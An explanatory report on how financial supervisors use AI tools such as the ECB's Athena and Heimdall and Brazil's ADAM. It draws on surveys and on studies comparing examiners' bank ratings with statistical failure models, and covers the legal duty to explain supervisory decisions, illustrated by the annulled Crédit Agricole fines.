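# Explainability and human judgement when financial supervisors use AI

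## What do financial supervisors use AI for?

Financial supervisors are public authorities that check whether banks, insurers, investment firms and markets are sound, follow the rules and treat their customers fairly. The word "supervisor" also refers to the people who work for these authorities. Some supervisors are central banks, such as the European Central Bank (ECB), which oversees the largest banks of the euro area together with national authorities. Others are separate agencies, such as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Most receive more documents and data than their staff can read closely, and many have built or bought digital tools to help, known as suptech (short for supervisory technology). A growing share of these tools use AI, which here includes both statistical models that learn from past data and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

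Financial supervisors can make a bank hold more capital or keep a candidate off its board, and they have to give reasons for these decisions. Many of the decisions rest on supervisory judgement, which is a reasoned assessment of a firm, and of what to do about it, where neither the rules nor the data settle the answer. For example, supervisors may have to judge whether a bank's board really challenges its chief executive. The worry about using AI in this work is that staff may be unable to explain a conclusion that a tool helped them reach, or may fail to notice what the tool missed. How serious this is depends on what the tools do and at what stage of the process they do it.

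### How supervision works

Supervision starts with the regular returns banks submit on their capital, loans, funding and earnings, along with their answers to one-off requests. Staff use this material for off-site monitoring, which is oversight based on reported data. They compare a bank with its peers and with its own past, and give it a risk score. The score largely determines how much attention the bank will get, since no authority can examine every firm closely. The Central Bank of Brazil alone supervises close to 1,900 entities, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (2025), a World Bank study by Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues.

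In on-site examinations, inspectors go further by reading the bank's internal records and questioning its staff. When inspecting credit risk, they check individual loan files to see whether the borrowers are as likely to repay as the bank claims. Based on the findings, the authority may tell the bank to repair its controls or set aside more money against bad loans, and supervisors follow up until the bank has done so. Serious breaches can lead to sanctions, from fines to the loss of a licence.

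Supervisors also rule on mergers and new owners, and vet the people whom banks want to appoint to their boards, which the ECB calls a fit and proper assessment. Most of the ECB's supervisory decisions are fit and proper assessments, according to an article in its newsletter, *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision* (Hoppe, 2025).

Each stage of supervision narrows what supervisors examine in the next. A bank with a low risk score may wait a long time for an inspection, and inspectors review only a sample of its loans. An AI tool can therefore matter a good deal to a firm even if it makes no decisions, because it influences where supervisors look.

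### Three kinds of tool, and what their mistakes do

An early-warning model estimates how likely a firm is to get into trouble within some period, say two years. Its builders fit a statistical or machine-learning model to past regulatory returns from banks that failed and banks that did not. The model then turns a bank's current financial ratios into a probability, and the authority picks a threshold above which staff take a closer look. A lower threshold catches more weak banks but also flags more sound ones.

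For a sound bank, a false alarm means extra data requests, perhaps an unnecessary inspection, and at worst a higher risk score with tougher requirements. The bank will notice the attention and can object. When the model misses a weak bank, nobody challenges the result, the bank's problems grow, and its creditors or the deposit insurer later bear the cost. Boeddu and colleagues surveyed 27 authorities in developing economies, and 78 per cent expected to use AI to forecast risk within about five years, so these models may soon become common there.

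Anomaly detectors pick out items in a dataset that differ from the rest or from what they should be, such as an odd transaction or a loan with too small a provision. During ECB stress tests, the STAR portal flags outliers in banks' submissions so that staff can concentrate on them. Another ECB system, OSICredit, relies partly on machine learning to help inspectors choose which credit files to review in a portfolio that may have millions of debtors. The Central Bank of Brazil's ADAM tool searches up to three million credit exposures for those where the lender has recognised too little expected loss.

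If ADAM or OSICredit flags a sound loan, a supervisor opens the file and should be able to clear it, so the firm loses some time. A bad loan that isn't flagged probably stays out of the sample. Mistakes matter much more when an alert feeds into enforcement. *Sebi taps AI in growing fight against market manipulation and fraud*, by Chakraborty and Bhatia, describes such a case at India's securities regulator, Sebi. In 2026 Sebi took action against a JPMorgan unit six days after the regulator's surveillance systems flagged suspicious activity in a new closing auction, according to an unnamed source. An alert from AI tools was among the factors behind the case. Sebi imposed a trading ban and impounded the alleged illegal gains. It has since lifted the ban, and the investigation continues. If the alert had been wrong and staff had believed it too quickly, a firm could have lost access to a market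 before the investigation was finished.

Language models are the newest AI tools in financial supervision, where much of the work involves documents. Prenio (2025), in *Starting with the basics*, surveyed 42 authorities for the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements, and sorted most of the uses they reported into three groups. Basic document processing covers drafting, editing, summarising and translating, often with public tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. Knowledge management covers chatbots that answer questions about the authority's own rules and past cases, usually by retrieving relevant passages and using them to write an answer with citations. In document review, the software does part of the assessment by checking a firm's submission against the rules. Most applications already in use are for basic processing, while experiments are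 concentrated in knowledge management and document review.

Two of the review tools that authorities described to Prenio suggest where this use of AI is heading. One reviews recovery plans, in which large banks set out how they would restore their finances after a severe shock. It checks whether the required elements are there, classifies them, gives a rationale and marks what a human needs to look at. Supervisors make the final evaluation. The other, still in development, will review minutes of board meetings. It will rate how far each director dominates the discussion, map the range of opinions, and assess the bank's reputational risk from what the directors said.

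A language model's false statements can read as smoothly as its true ones. If the recovery-plan tool reports an element as missing when it is on page 140, the bank has to answer an undeserved criticism, but it can point to the page. If a summary leaves out the paragraph in which the bank discloses a problem, the supervisor never asks about it. A wrong rating of the board minutes may be the worst of these errors for the firm, because it can't point to a page that settles how dominant a chairman is. Pedro Machado, one of the ECB's representatives on its Supervisory Board, had such errors in mind when he called "wrong but confident" answers "outright dangerous" in a speech in Lisbon (Machado (2025), *Artificial intelligence and supervision*).

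### The ECB's tools

The ECB's tools are among the better documented. Machado and Hoppe describe six, which together are used at most stages of the process.

| Tool | What it prepares | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Agora | Brings supervisory data on banks together in one place, so that staff can combine datasets and search them | Choose the questions and interpret the figures |
| Athena | Searches millions of pages, translates and summarises them, and answers questions with sources | Select the documents, pose the questions, weigh the answers |
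| Delphi | Shows market indicators and news about each bank on one dashboard | Judge whether a signal calls for action |
| Heimdall | Translates the questionnaires of board candidates and flags possible issues | Assess the candidate and decide |
| Medusa | Collects the documents on findings and measures, with search, charts and statistics | Work out the findings and the measures |
| Navi | Draws the ownership and funding links between firms as a network | Judge the risks and conflicts of interest, and rule on the application |

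None of the six, as the two men describe them, produces a probability that a bank will fail. Delphi is the closest to an early-warning model, but it gives staff a stream of signals to interpret. Athena and Heimdall work on language. Navi mainly lets staff see a network structure that a spreadsheet hides, though they can also run algorithms on the network to look for anomalies. Machado calls Agora plumbing, and other authorities would probably agree that plumbing comes first. When the International Organization of Securities Commissions asked 49 securities regulators in early 2025 what makes suptech possible, they pointed to access to data, according to XBRL International's *IOSCO maps the rise of SupTech, and AI’s appetite for good data* (2026).

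In an on-site inspection, the bank sends the inspectors many documents, often in its national language, and Athena translates them into English. The inspectors choose which documents to concentrate on and give the tool a list of questions they have to address. Athena answers from those documents and cites the exact source of each piece of information, and the inspectors are supposed to do the thinking from there.

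Machado stresses that the tools do not make decisions. He said that Heimdall "does not decide" but "prepares the ground" for staff to apply judgement to complex cases. Staff surely do make the final decisions, but his description leaves open how much judgement has already gone into the preparation. Heimdall flags potential issues against evaluation criteria that somebody had to choose, and a busy expert may well read a questionnaire with no flags faster than one with four. An inspector who works from Athena's answers can check every source it cites, but will find it harder to check the sources it left out.

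There is some evidence that the tools save time. The average fit and proper assessment took 109 days in 2023 and 97 in 2024, a fall of about 11 per cent. Hoppe says Heimdall, which came into wide use in late 2023, contributed to the fall. However, the comparison covers only two years, has no control group and comes from the institution that built the tool. More importantly, faster assessments are not necessarily better. Machado argues that the main gain from AI is quality, because supervisors can read more and link more sources, but he does not measure it.

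The two accounts also differ in small ways on how finished the tools are. In May 2025 Hoppe wrote that users could already "chat" with Agora's data, but in October Machado said they would "soon" be able to question it in plain English. Public descriptions of suptech often mix tools already in use with tools still to come, which can make it harder to tell how many authorities use AI.

### How many authorities use AI?

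The highest recent figure for AI adoption comes from a yearly benchmark of supervisors by the trade publication Central Banking. *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) reports that 25.7 per cent of 35 institutions had no AI in use in 2026, which leaves 26 institutions, or 74.3 per cent, using it. The share a year earlier was 24.2 per cent, or about eight of the 33 institutions covered in *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* (2025). The samples are small and may include different institutions, but a change of that size is hard to attribute to chance. Most of the AI use seems to be office work, however. Summarising and preparing documents are the most common uses in *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* (2026), while 45.7 per cent of respondents use AI to analyse data.

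CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* opens by saying that 85 per cent of authorities in advanced economies and 53 per cent in developing ones use AI-powered suptech. (CGAP is a financial inclusion partnership based at the World Bank.) The brief later gives the same percentages for suptech of any kind, and attributes them to a 2025 survey by the Cambridge SupTech Lab and the firm Digital Transformation Solutions. The later description is almost certainly the right one. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that the survey counted authorities with at least one suptech tool, which can be something without AI, such as a portal for uploading returns, and found 197 of them. The Lab described the survey's previous edition in the same terms in its *The SupTech Pulse bi weekly newsletter 16*.

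CGAP cites much lower numbers from the same survey for AI specifically. Of 120 authorities in developing economies, 30 per cent were piloting AI tools or making limited use of them, up from 17 per cent in 2024, and 18 per cent used generative AI, which produces text or other content.

Other surveys found different levels of adoption. In early 2025, 32 of the 42 authorities in Prenio's survey were experimenting with generative AI, developing it or using it, but only 12 had got as far as using it. His respondents belong to a network for sharing experience with suptech, so they are more likely than most authorities to be interested. A Cambridge survey of 130 authorities, run from October 2025 to January 2026, found that two in ten had "advanced" adoption, less than half the rate among financial firms, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight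 concerns* (2026).

Much of the variation in reported AI use comes from how the question is asked. Among the 27 authorities Boeddu and colleagues surveyed, 74 per cent had staff who used generative AI to some extent, but only three (11 per cent) used AI to support core supervisory functions. Using Copilot to tidy up a letter counts towards the first figure but not the second. Prenio asked how deeply the tools were embedded and found only one authority where staff needed a generative AI application to complete a supervisory process. Elsewhere, staff mostly used the tools at their own discretion, and some hardly used them.

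Supervisors' use of AI may change quickly. The FCA has announced that it wants to become an "agentic regulator" that uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little human direction. According to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026), one agent will supervise around 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets, with the stated aim of freeing human supervisors for more complex work. Brazil's central bank similarly finds its tools particularly valuable for lower-risk entities that would not be a priority for inspection. This reasoning is sensible because these firms would otherwise get the least attention, but a human is also least likely to check them when a tool flags nothing.

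### What authorities worry about

Boeddu and colleagues also asked their 27 authorities, 17 of them in Africa, to name up to five top risks of using AI in their own supervision. Nineteen chose lack of transparency, the "black box" problem, more than chose any other risk. Data security and cybersecurity ranked above it when the researchers weighted the answers by rank. A black box is a system whose users cannot tell how its inputs led to its output, because it is complex, secret or both. Such a system lacks explainability, which is how far someone can explain its output to a particular person for a particular purpose.

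Thirteen authorities chose operational risks from "overreliance on AI or malfunctioning of AI-enabled systems". That option covers both staff who rely too heavily on a tool and tools that malfunction, so not all thirteen were necessarily concerned about overreliance. Sixty-three per cent of respondents did not believe that the risks of AI in supervision outweigh the benefits.

Boeddu and colleagues also warn that if supervisors come to rely widely on certain AI tools to monitor markets or assess risks to the whole financial system, they could end up with common blind spots, meaning classes of risks that they systematically fail to look for or see. Overreliance might also limit the growth of institutional knowledge, which is what an authority's staff collectively know about firms, past cases and methods, much of it unwritten. They think this second danger is greatest where supervision is young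 or relies heavily on judgement. In market conduct, for example, a supervisor has to decide whether a practice is unfair to customers, and a newcomer who starts out with an AI system's answers may never learn to reach or criticise such a conclusion alone. The concern extends beyond developing economies. Machado counts deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse or the failure to acquire it because a tool does the work, among the ECB's own risks.

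Both warnings are plausible, but they rest on interviews with authorities and experts and on the researchers' own reasoning, not on measurements. Only three of the 27 authorities surveyed used AI in core supervision, so hardly any had used it for long enough, or for important enough work, to know whether the warnings were right.

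## What does human judgement add to a statistical model of a bank?

Suppose a mid-sized bank has doubled its lending to property developers in three years. It reports few losses, and its capital is well above the minimum. A supervisor first has to find out whether the loans are as good as the accounts suggest, which may mean reading loan files and questioning the people who approved them. She then has to weigh what she finds, for example loose lending standards against managers who are competent and quick to correct mistakes. She also has to predict how the bank would fare if property prices fell. If the answer worries her, she has to choose a measure, such as a warning letter, a limit on dividends or a higher capital requirement, and decide whether to act now or wait for the next quarter's figures.

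Supervisory judgement has five parts: finding facts that are not in the data, weighing the facts, predicting, choosing a measure, and deciding when to act. Early-warning models are designed to predict. They also weigh facts in a limited sense, because fitting a model to past failures fixes how much each financial ratio counts, but the weights work the same way for every bank. A model can't give weak earnings less weight at one bank because its owner has promised new capital, unless somebody records such promises as data. It also can't uncover a fact that nobody has reported, although an anomaly detector can help supervisors choose which loan file to open.

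With enough past cases, a model might estimate how a dividend limit affects banks of a certain type. But whether a safer bank is worth the loans it will no longer make depends on what the authority is trying to achieve, and cannot be decided just by collecting more data on banks.

*AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a World Bank paper by Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025), divides the work in a similar way. It counts collecting, validating and cross-checking data as routine tasks that AI can largely take over, while supervisors use their expertise to interpret trends, propose remedies and decide how to react. The paper predicts that humans will go on making all the critical decisions even in the long term, partly because authorities will probably never collect all the detailed data that full automation would need. That prediction may be too generous to humans on one point, because models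 have done rather well when researchers have compared them with examiners at interpreting a bank's figures.

### Losses that only an examiner finds

Most of the evidence on examiners comes from the United States, where an on-site examination ends with a rating from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). The rating is known as CAMELS after the six things it covers: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Older studies call it CAMEL because sensitivity to market risk was added later. Authorities keep the ratings confidential, but economists with access have compared them with banks' public quarterly accounts and with what later happened to the banks.

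*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) covers every examination of a US commercial bank from 2000 to 2023, more than 200,000 of them. About 550 of the roughly 10,000 banks failed in that time. Banks have a good deal of freedom over when to admit that a loan is going bad. Just after an examination, a bank becomes much more likely to revise accounts it has already filed, especially if it is in trouble. Revisions that follow examinations can explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. No model could have used those losses earlier, because they were not in the accounts until an examiner insisted on them.

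Examiners also learn things that never reach the accounts, such as how well a bank's internal controls work. Beyhaghi, Chae, Curti and Gerlach try to measure this in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*. They predict each bank's rating from public data and treat the gap between the predicted and actual ratings as the examiner's own contribution. Tomy (2026), a University of Chicago researcher who discussed the paper, puts that contribution at 20 to 30 per cent of the variation in ratings. Columbia University's school of public affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2026) summarises a related finding that ratings carry more information when examiners work on site and when they are based near the bank.

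Tomy doubts that the gap measures what examiners know. Her objection is easiest to see in the equation she uses for a rating *R*:

*R* = α + β*X* + γ*Z* + *u*

Here *X* stands for public data on the bank, *Z* for what the examiner has learned privately, and *u* for everything else, including the examiner's temperament and errors. Researchers cannot observe *Z*, so they estimate the equation with *X* alone. The residual then combines the examiner's private knowledge with noise and any public data the model omits, which makes the examiner's contribution look larger than it is. The contribution can also look too small if examiners mostly find hidden trouble at banks whose public ratios are already poor, because the regression then counts part of what they find as an effect of the ratios. The figure of 20 to 30 per cent therefore suggests that examiners do more than restate public data, but we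 shouldn't use it to measure how much more.

### Examiners against models

In *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, Cole and Gunther (1995) made one of the clearest comparisons between a statistical model and examiners' ratings. They used seven ratios from banks' accounts, including measures of capital, income, overdue loans and large deposits that can be withdrawn quickly. They fitted a probit model, a standard formula for turning several figures into a probability, to US banks' accounts at the end of 1985 and failures over roughly the next two years. They then used the model with figures for the end of 1987 to rank 9,880 banks by predicted risk, and separately ranked the same banks by their most recent examination rating. Between April 1988 and March 1990, 244 of the banks failed, and Cole and Gunther counted how many of these each method had placed among its worst 10 per cent.

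Among banks with ratings based on data from the latest quarter, the ratings identified 89 per cent of the failures and the model 87 per cent. When the sample also included ratings up to three quarters old, the ratings identified 78 per cent and the model 85 per cent. For the 2,008 banks whose ratings were based on data at least a year old, the ratings identified 59 per cent and the model 95 per cent. *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), the version Cole and Gunther published three years later, dates the decline in the ratings' accuracy to the second or third quarter after the examination.

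An old rating is understandably worse than new accounts, but it is surprising that examiners who had just been through a bank's books did hardly better than seven ratios. Part of the explanation, as Cole and Gunther point out, is that the model benefits from the examination too. Examiners make a bank write down its bad loans, and the losses appear in its next accounts, which the model uses. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the examiners, whose ratings are meant to describe a bank's condition, not to forecast failure. Because there are only five grades, the researchers had to rank banks within each grade by a rule of their own.

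Models of this type are also limited because they learn from past bank failures. Cole and Gunther estimate that a model needs 50 to 100 failures, but only 11 US banks failed in 1994. When the next crisis arrives, the model may still be based on the causes of the last one.

Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, studied how long an examiner's private knowledge remains informative about a bank's current condition. Using nearly 49,500 full examinations from 1989 to 1995, they compared two models for predicting a bank's new rating. The first used only public accounts and similar information, and the second added the bank's previous rating. They estimated both models on one year's examinations and tested them on the next year's. In 1990, for banks whose previous rating was up to six quarters old, the first model predicted about 67 per cent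 of the new ratings correctly and the second about 75 per cent. For banks with older ratings, both predicted about 40 per cent correctly.

Over the whole period, the previous rating remained useful for six to twelve quarters. For banks already rated 3, 4 or 5, it was useful for only three to six quarters, presumably because troubled banks change faster. A possible weakness of the study is that it uses one examiner's opinion to predict another's. An old rating could help simply because examiners hesitate to contradict their predecessors, in which case some of its apparent value comes from habit rather than knowledge of the bank.

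Cole and Gunther ask whether a rating is more accurate than a model, while Hirtle and Lopez ask whether adding a rating improves a model. Their findings about how quickly ratings go stale can both hold, because an old rating can be less accurate than the model and still contain information the model lacks. Wheelock and Wilson (2005), in *The Contribution of On-Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model*, likewise found that ratings help to explain bank failures within a statistical model. Whether examiners improve the model is the more useful question for an authority deciding what to do with them.

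### What the newer data add

Correia and colleagues repeat the comparison with ratings from 2000 to 2023. They measure accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen failing bank a worse score than a randomly chosen surviving one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The figures below come from tests on years whose data had not yet been used to fit the model. The accounts model uses income, reliance on expensive funding, and growth in lending.

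| Time until failure | Rating | Accounts | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 2 to 3 years | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 4 to 5 years | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Examiners predict bank failures slightly better than the statistical model over one year, but clearly worse after that. Judged by AUC, combining the two seems to add nothing over one year. However, when failures are rare, a system can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms, and only about 0.3 per cent of banks in this sample fail in a given year. A system based on ratings can catch close to 90 per cent of failures while raising a false alarm for about 5 per cent of sound banks. Among 10,000 banks, that means catching about 26 of 29 failures and wrongly flagging about 500 others.

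The study also measures what share of flagged banks fail, and combining ratings with accounts does much better on this measure. When each method is set strictly enough to catch only a tenth of the coming failures, about 28 per cent of the banks flagged by rating fail within the year, compared with 30 per cent of those flagged from their accounts and 50 per cent of those flagged using both. This is probably the best evidence that examiners' ratings and models capture different information. But a regression combined the two mechanically, and a person who sees both a score and a file may not combine them as well.

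Correia and colleagues conclude from the one-year results that supervisors are well informed about troubled banks. Tomy considers predicting failure one year ahead an easy test, because simple accounting ratios have done this for corporate bankruptcy since the 1960s. She also suspects that examiners may give the worst rating only once everyone can see that the bank will fail, perhaps to protect their reputation. A more basic problem is that a US bank usually fails because the authorities decide to close it, so a bad rating partly predicts what the people who gave it will do next.

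The researchers also seem to have moved some way in this direction. The abstract of the October 2025 version of *Supervising Failing Banks* opened its findings with how accurately supervisors anticipate failures. The July 2026 revision instead stresses that closure decisions rest on hard information about a bank's book equity (its capital according to its accounts), and that supervision helps produce this information by making banks recognise losses.

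In *Failing Banks* (2024), the same three economists found that US bank failures from 1863 onwards were highly predictable from simple public accounts. But those accounts are partly the examiners' work, so a model that performs well today might perform worse if supervisors used it to replace most examinations. When the economists excluded revisions to the accounts, the model's one-year AUC barely fell, from 0.933 to 0.929 for a version without loan growth, so corrections after the fact explain little of its success. Banks may still report more honestly in the first place because they expect an examiner, though, and a test on data from a well-examined banking system can't detect that, which makes the size of the danger hard to judge.

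The examiners' weakness at longer horizons comes from giving too little weight to fast loan growth. Banks that expand their lending fast are more likely to fail several years later, yet their ratings are only slightly worse than those of slow-growing banks. From 2000 to 2007, when US credit grew very quickly, the share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed historically low. The bank in the opening example, with its booming property loans and healthy accounts, is the kind that examiners have tended to pass. Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors may neglect distant risks, as investors do, or may see the risk but hesitate because restraining a bank that turns out to be sound could do economic and political harm.

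Most people would not now call any of these models AI, but a more complex model may not do much better. *Forecasting High-Risk Composite CAMELS Ratings* (Gaul, Jones and Uysal, 2019) tested five statistical learning models and two ways of combining forecasts on US ratings from 1984 to 2015. It concluded that the logit model, a simple formula similar to the probit and already widely used, performed close enough to the others to be adequate. Combining forecasts improved the results modestly. The study is some years old and used only financial data, so it does not show what a language model could get from board minutes or loan files. It does suggest that the accounts contain a limited amount of information, and that an authority would want clear evidence of a gain before accepting a less transparent model of the same ratios.

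### Same bank, different examiner

The main argument against relying on examiners' judgement alone is that they give different scores to banks with the same figures, whereas a model gives those banks the same score.

A federal agency and the state regulator take turns examining many smaller state-chartered US banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. In 2014, Agarwal and co-authors compared the ratings that the two gave to the same bank and found that federal examiners were systematically tougher. The schedule determines whose turn it is, so the gap does not arise from federal examiners visiting worse banks. Tomy attributes it to incentives, since state examiners may worry more about local credit and jobs, and federal examiners about the stability of the whole system. Examiners also tend to become stricter late, during downturns and after crises.

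Correia and colleagues then asked what happened to the banks that drew the tougher examiner at the start of the 2008 financial crisis. A harsh early rating kept a bank under scrutiny, because at the height of the crisis supervisors had too few staff and concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled. Banks under stricter supervision recognised more losses and paid much less in dividends than otherwise similar banks. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where the average chance of failure was 3.4 per cent. They closed about a year sooner and cost the deposit insurer less, but they also lent less, including in categories where defaults were relatively low.

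The experiment covers banks with less than $10 billion in assets, so its results may not apply to the largest banks. Even so, it weakens the case for expert judgement, because what happened to some banks depended on whose turn it was to examine them. As Tomy observes, this doesn't mean the tougher examiners were right. The study shows that strictness has benefits and drawbacks, but it doesn't establish how much strictness is best.

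A model would be more consistent than examiners, but whether it would be fairer depends partly on what its builders train it to predict. The models of Gaul and colleagues learn to predict ratings. A model trained this way on both state and federal ratings will learn some average of the two groups' leniency, including any tendency to be lenient in a boom, and apply it to every bank. A model trained on failures depends less on examiners' opinions, although supervisors also decide which banks to close. When examiners disagree about a bank because one of them has noticed something, a model that averages out the disagreement loses that information.

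Perhaps the sensible use of a consistent score is to prompt questions to the examiner. If a bank's rating is much better than its figures would predict, the examiner may know something reassuring, or may be lenient. Asking her which it is takes little effort, and the answer is useful in both cases.

### Seeing a problem and acting on it

Silicon Valley Bank was rated 2, or "satisfactory", before it failed in March 2023. In data from Correia and colleagues, banks rated 1 or 2 almost never fail within three years, and only 7 per cent of failing banks still had such a rating in their last year. The way the bank failed was also unusual, because US authorities nearly always close a bank by their own decision, without a sudden outflow of deposits first. The researchers contrast Silicon Valley Bank with this pattern.

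The rating led critics to say that supervisors had been unaware of the bank's risks. But a bank can also keep a good rating until it collapses because staff see its weakness and give it more time, or hesitate to downgrade a firm that is growing and profitable. The rating alone doesn't show whether supervisors failed to detect the risk or failed to act on it. The difference matters for AI because a better early-warning model can help staff who have missed a risk, but gives no new information to those who already know about it.

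Supervisors find it difficult to act in time even when a bank's trouble is plain. Prompt corrective action, the most drastic US enforcement procedure, depends on how far a bank's capital has fallen below set thresholds. Only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had been subject to it, although one might expect such a rule to remove the temptation to wait. Correia and colleagues found that most failing banks fall far below the thresholds only in their last months, after their condition has worsened for years. About 20 per cent were critically short of capital within a year of failure, and about 57 per cent within three months.

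Supervisors did use milder measures earlier. More than 80 per cent of the banks that failed had faced some public enforcement action, compared with 35 per cent of the others. Tomy suspects that these actions may also come late. A model could flag a bank sooner than a capital threshold does, since loan growth gives some warning four or five years ahead. But that early, the warning is weak and most of the banks flagged will survive, so a rule that punished them automatically would do a lot of harm. Somebody has to decide how much intervention a modest increase in risk justifies, and the crisis results show that both intervening and holding back can do harm.

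### When a tool sends the supervisor

The studies so far compare examiners with models. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in an article for Financial Forum, study what happens when supervisors follow up on a tool's alert. In what they call suptech events, a tool at the Central Bank of Brazil triggers supervisory scrutiny of a bank over possible problems, such as inconsistencies in how it reports its risks or non-compliance with rules. They used difference-in-differences, comparing banks that had an event with banks that did not, before and after the event.

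After an event, banks classified more of their loans as non-performing and raised their provisions, the money they set aside for expected losses, by around 20 per cent. They also cut credit to less creditworthy firms by nearly 5 per cent. This affected those firms, but the researchers found little impact on the wider economy.

Banks corrected the loans that the supervisor questioned, but they also cut new risky lending. Degryse and colleagues attribute this cut to moral suasion, which means influencing a bank by making clear what the authority expects rather than by punishing it. In their view, a bank learns from an event how the supervisor thinks about risk and how much the supervisor can now see. They point out that the effects were stronger when the event concerned non-compliance, where the expectation is clearest, and when a more experienced supervisor handled it. The effects were also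 stronger at banks far from the authority, where visits are harder. Other banks in the same municipality also improved their reporting, even though they had no event themselves.

The result for experienced supervisors is the most relevant one here. If the alert alone produced the effect, it should not matter who followed it up. The researchers think experienced staff are better at conveying the authority's concerns, so persuasion would be another thing people add to a model. Another possible explanation is that the central bank may give experienced staff the more serious cases, where there is more to correct. Neighbouring banks also seem to be responding at least as much to fear of being caught as to a better understanding of what the supervisor wants.

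The comparison has its own weakness, because a tool of this kind picks banks where something already looks wrong, and some of them might have raised their provisions anyway. One of the three researchers also works for the central bank whose tool they studied. Still, the study followed what banks did after real alerts, which few accounts of suptech do. But it had no group of banks whose alerts went out without a supervisor, so it cannot show how much of the 20 per cent rise in provisions the tool alone would have produced.

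## To whom must a supervisor explain a decision that AI helped to make?

A bank has little reason to ask how an AI tool found a bad loan if it agrees with its supervisor that the loan is bad, but much more reason if it disputes a fine or a higher capital requirement that the supervisor wants to impose.

Suppose a model moves a bank from the middle of its peer group into the riskiest tenth, and the staff who oversee it then propose a higher capital requirement. The examiner who uses the model, the officials who approve the proposal, the bank, a court, parliament and the public may all want to know why. They need different explanations, depending on what each can do with the information.

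### What each audience needs

The examiner needs an explanation she can check against the bank's records. If the score rose because overdue property loans doubled, she can read the loan files. If it rose because the bank entered a figure in thousands instead of millions, she can ask for a corrected return and ignore the score. She also needs to know what the model leaves out, such as a planned sale of the property business, so she can weigh it herself.

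The decision-makers are further from the evidence than the examiner is. At the ECB, the Supervisory Board drafts decisions, which are adopted unless the Governing Council objects, and members of either body are unlikely to read loan files. They need to know how much of the staff's case depends on the model's score, how often the model has been wrong about similar banks, and what staff did to check it this time. They can then send the proposal back or choose a milder measure. A chart of the ratios that raised the score is less useful to them than to the examiner, and may make the case look more thorough than it was.

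A bank facing a capital requirement needs to know which facts the authority relied on, what standard it applied, and what would have to change for the requirement to be lowered. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, lists three things an explanation can offer the person who receives it: understanding, grounds for contesting the decision, and knowledge of how to get a different one. He is writing about consumers who apply for credit, but the bank wants the same things, and the model's formula may not help it with any of them.

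EU judges check whether the authority got its facts right, followed the procedure, applied the legal criteria and avoided obvious errors of assessment. They can annul a decision that fails on one of these points, but they don't decide how much capital a bank needs. To review a decision, they have to be able to follow the reasoning from the facts to the result.

Parliament and the public can't usually learn why a bank got a particular requirement, because professional secrecy covers the details. But they can ask what the authority uses its tools for, how often the tools are wrong, and whether small banks get more flags than large ones with similar figures. The European Parliament receives a yearly report on the ECB's supervision and can question the chair of the Supervisory Board. Members of the Parliament are also among the few outsiders who might ask about cases in which the authority did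 nothing. Such cases are unlikely to reach a court, since the bank has no reason to complain.

An explanation that works for one of these groups may fail another. Górski describes research in which lawyers received passages of text where software had marked the most relevant fragments. The lawyers, who are used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, were unsure what to make of them. Azzutti and Batista, in *Challenges for AI-Enhanced Banking Supervision*, argue that explanations should suit the knowledge and psychological needs of their recipients.

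### The duty to give reasons

The law protects the bank most clearly. In the EU, Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a right to good administration, which includes a hearing before an adverse decision, access to one's file, and the administration's duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires legal acts to state the reasons for them.

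More detailed rules apply within the Single Supervisory Mechanism, the euro area's system of banking supervision. The ECB must give the material facts and legal reasons for its supervisory decisions. Except in urgent cases, it may use only facts and objections on which the bank has been able to comment. The bank can see its file, but not confidential information, which may include the authority's internal documents. If staff record a model's score only in an internal note, the bank may never learn that it exists. A bank that finds the reasons inadequate can ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review to review the decision, or go to court.

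In 2018 the ECB fined three companies in the French banking group Crédit Agricole €4.3 million, €300,000 and €200,000 for classifying capital instruments as Common Equity Tier 1, the highest-quality form of bank capital, without first asking permission. The companies challenged the fines in court. In July 2020 the General Court of the EU agreed that they had broken the rule through negligence and that the ECB had respected their right to be heard, but it annulled the fines because the ECB had not given adequate reasons for the amounts.

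The ECB could have fined each company up to 10 per cent of the group's yearly turnover. Such wide discretion makes a sufficient statement of reasons even more important, according to the court's press release, *The General Court delivers its first four judgments* (General Court of the European Union, 2020). In its decisions, the ECB mentioned the seriousness of the breach, its duration, the degree of fault and some mitigating circumstances, but did not explain how it calculated the fines from these factors. It also left out the size of the bank, which it had itself described as particularly relevant. The judges therefore could not check whether the fines were effective, proportionate and dissuasive, as the law requires.

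Many explanations of AI tools resemble the reasoning that the court rejected, although the case did not involve AI. A screen that lists the five main factors behind a bank's risk score, but not how they produced the score, leaves out much the same thing as the ECB's decisions did.

The victory made little financial difference to the group. In July 2022 the European Central Bank (2022) fined Crédit Agricole S.A. €4,275,000, which was €25,000 less than before, and in a second decision the European Central Bank (2022) again fined the investment bank €300,000. But according to Debrecen Sun's *ECB confirms sanctions on Crédit Agricole for classifying shares as CET1 capital*, the ECB now applies a guide when it sets penalties, so a bank can compare its fine with the guide.

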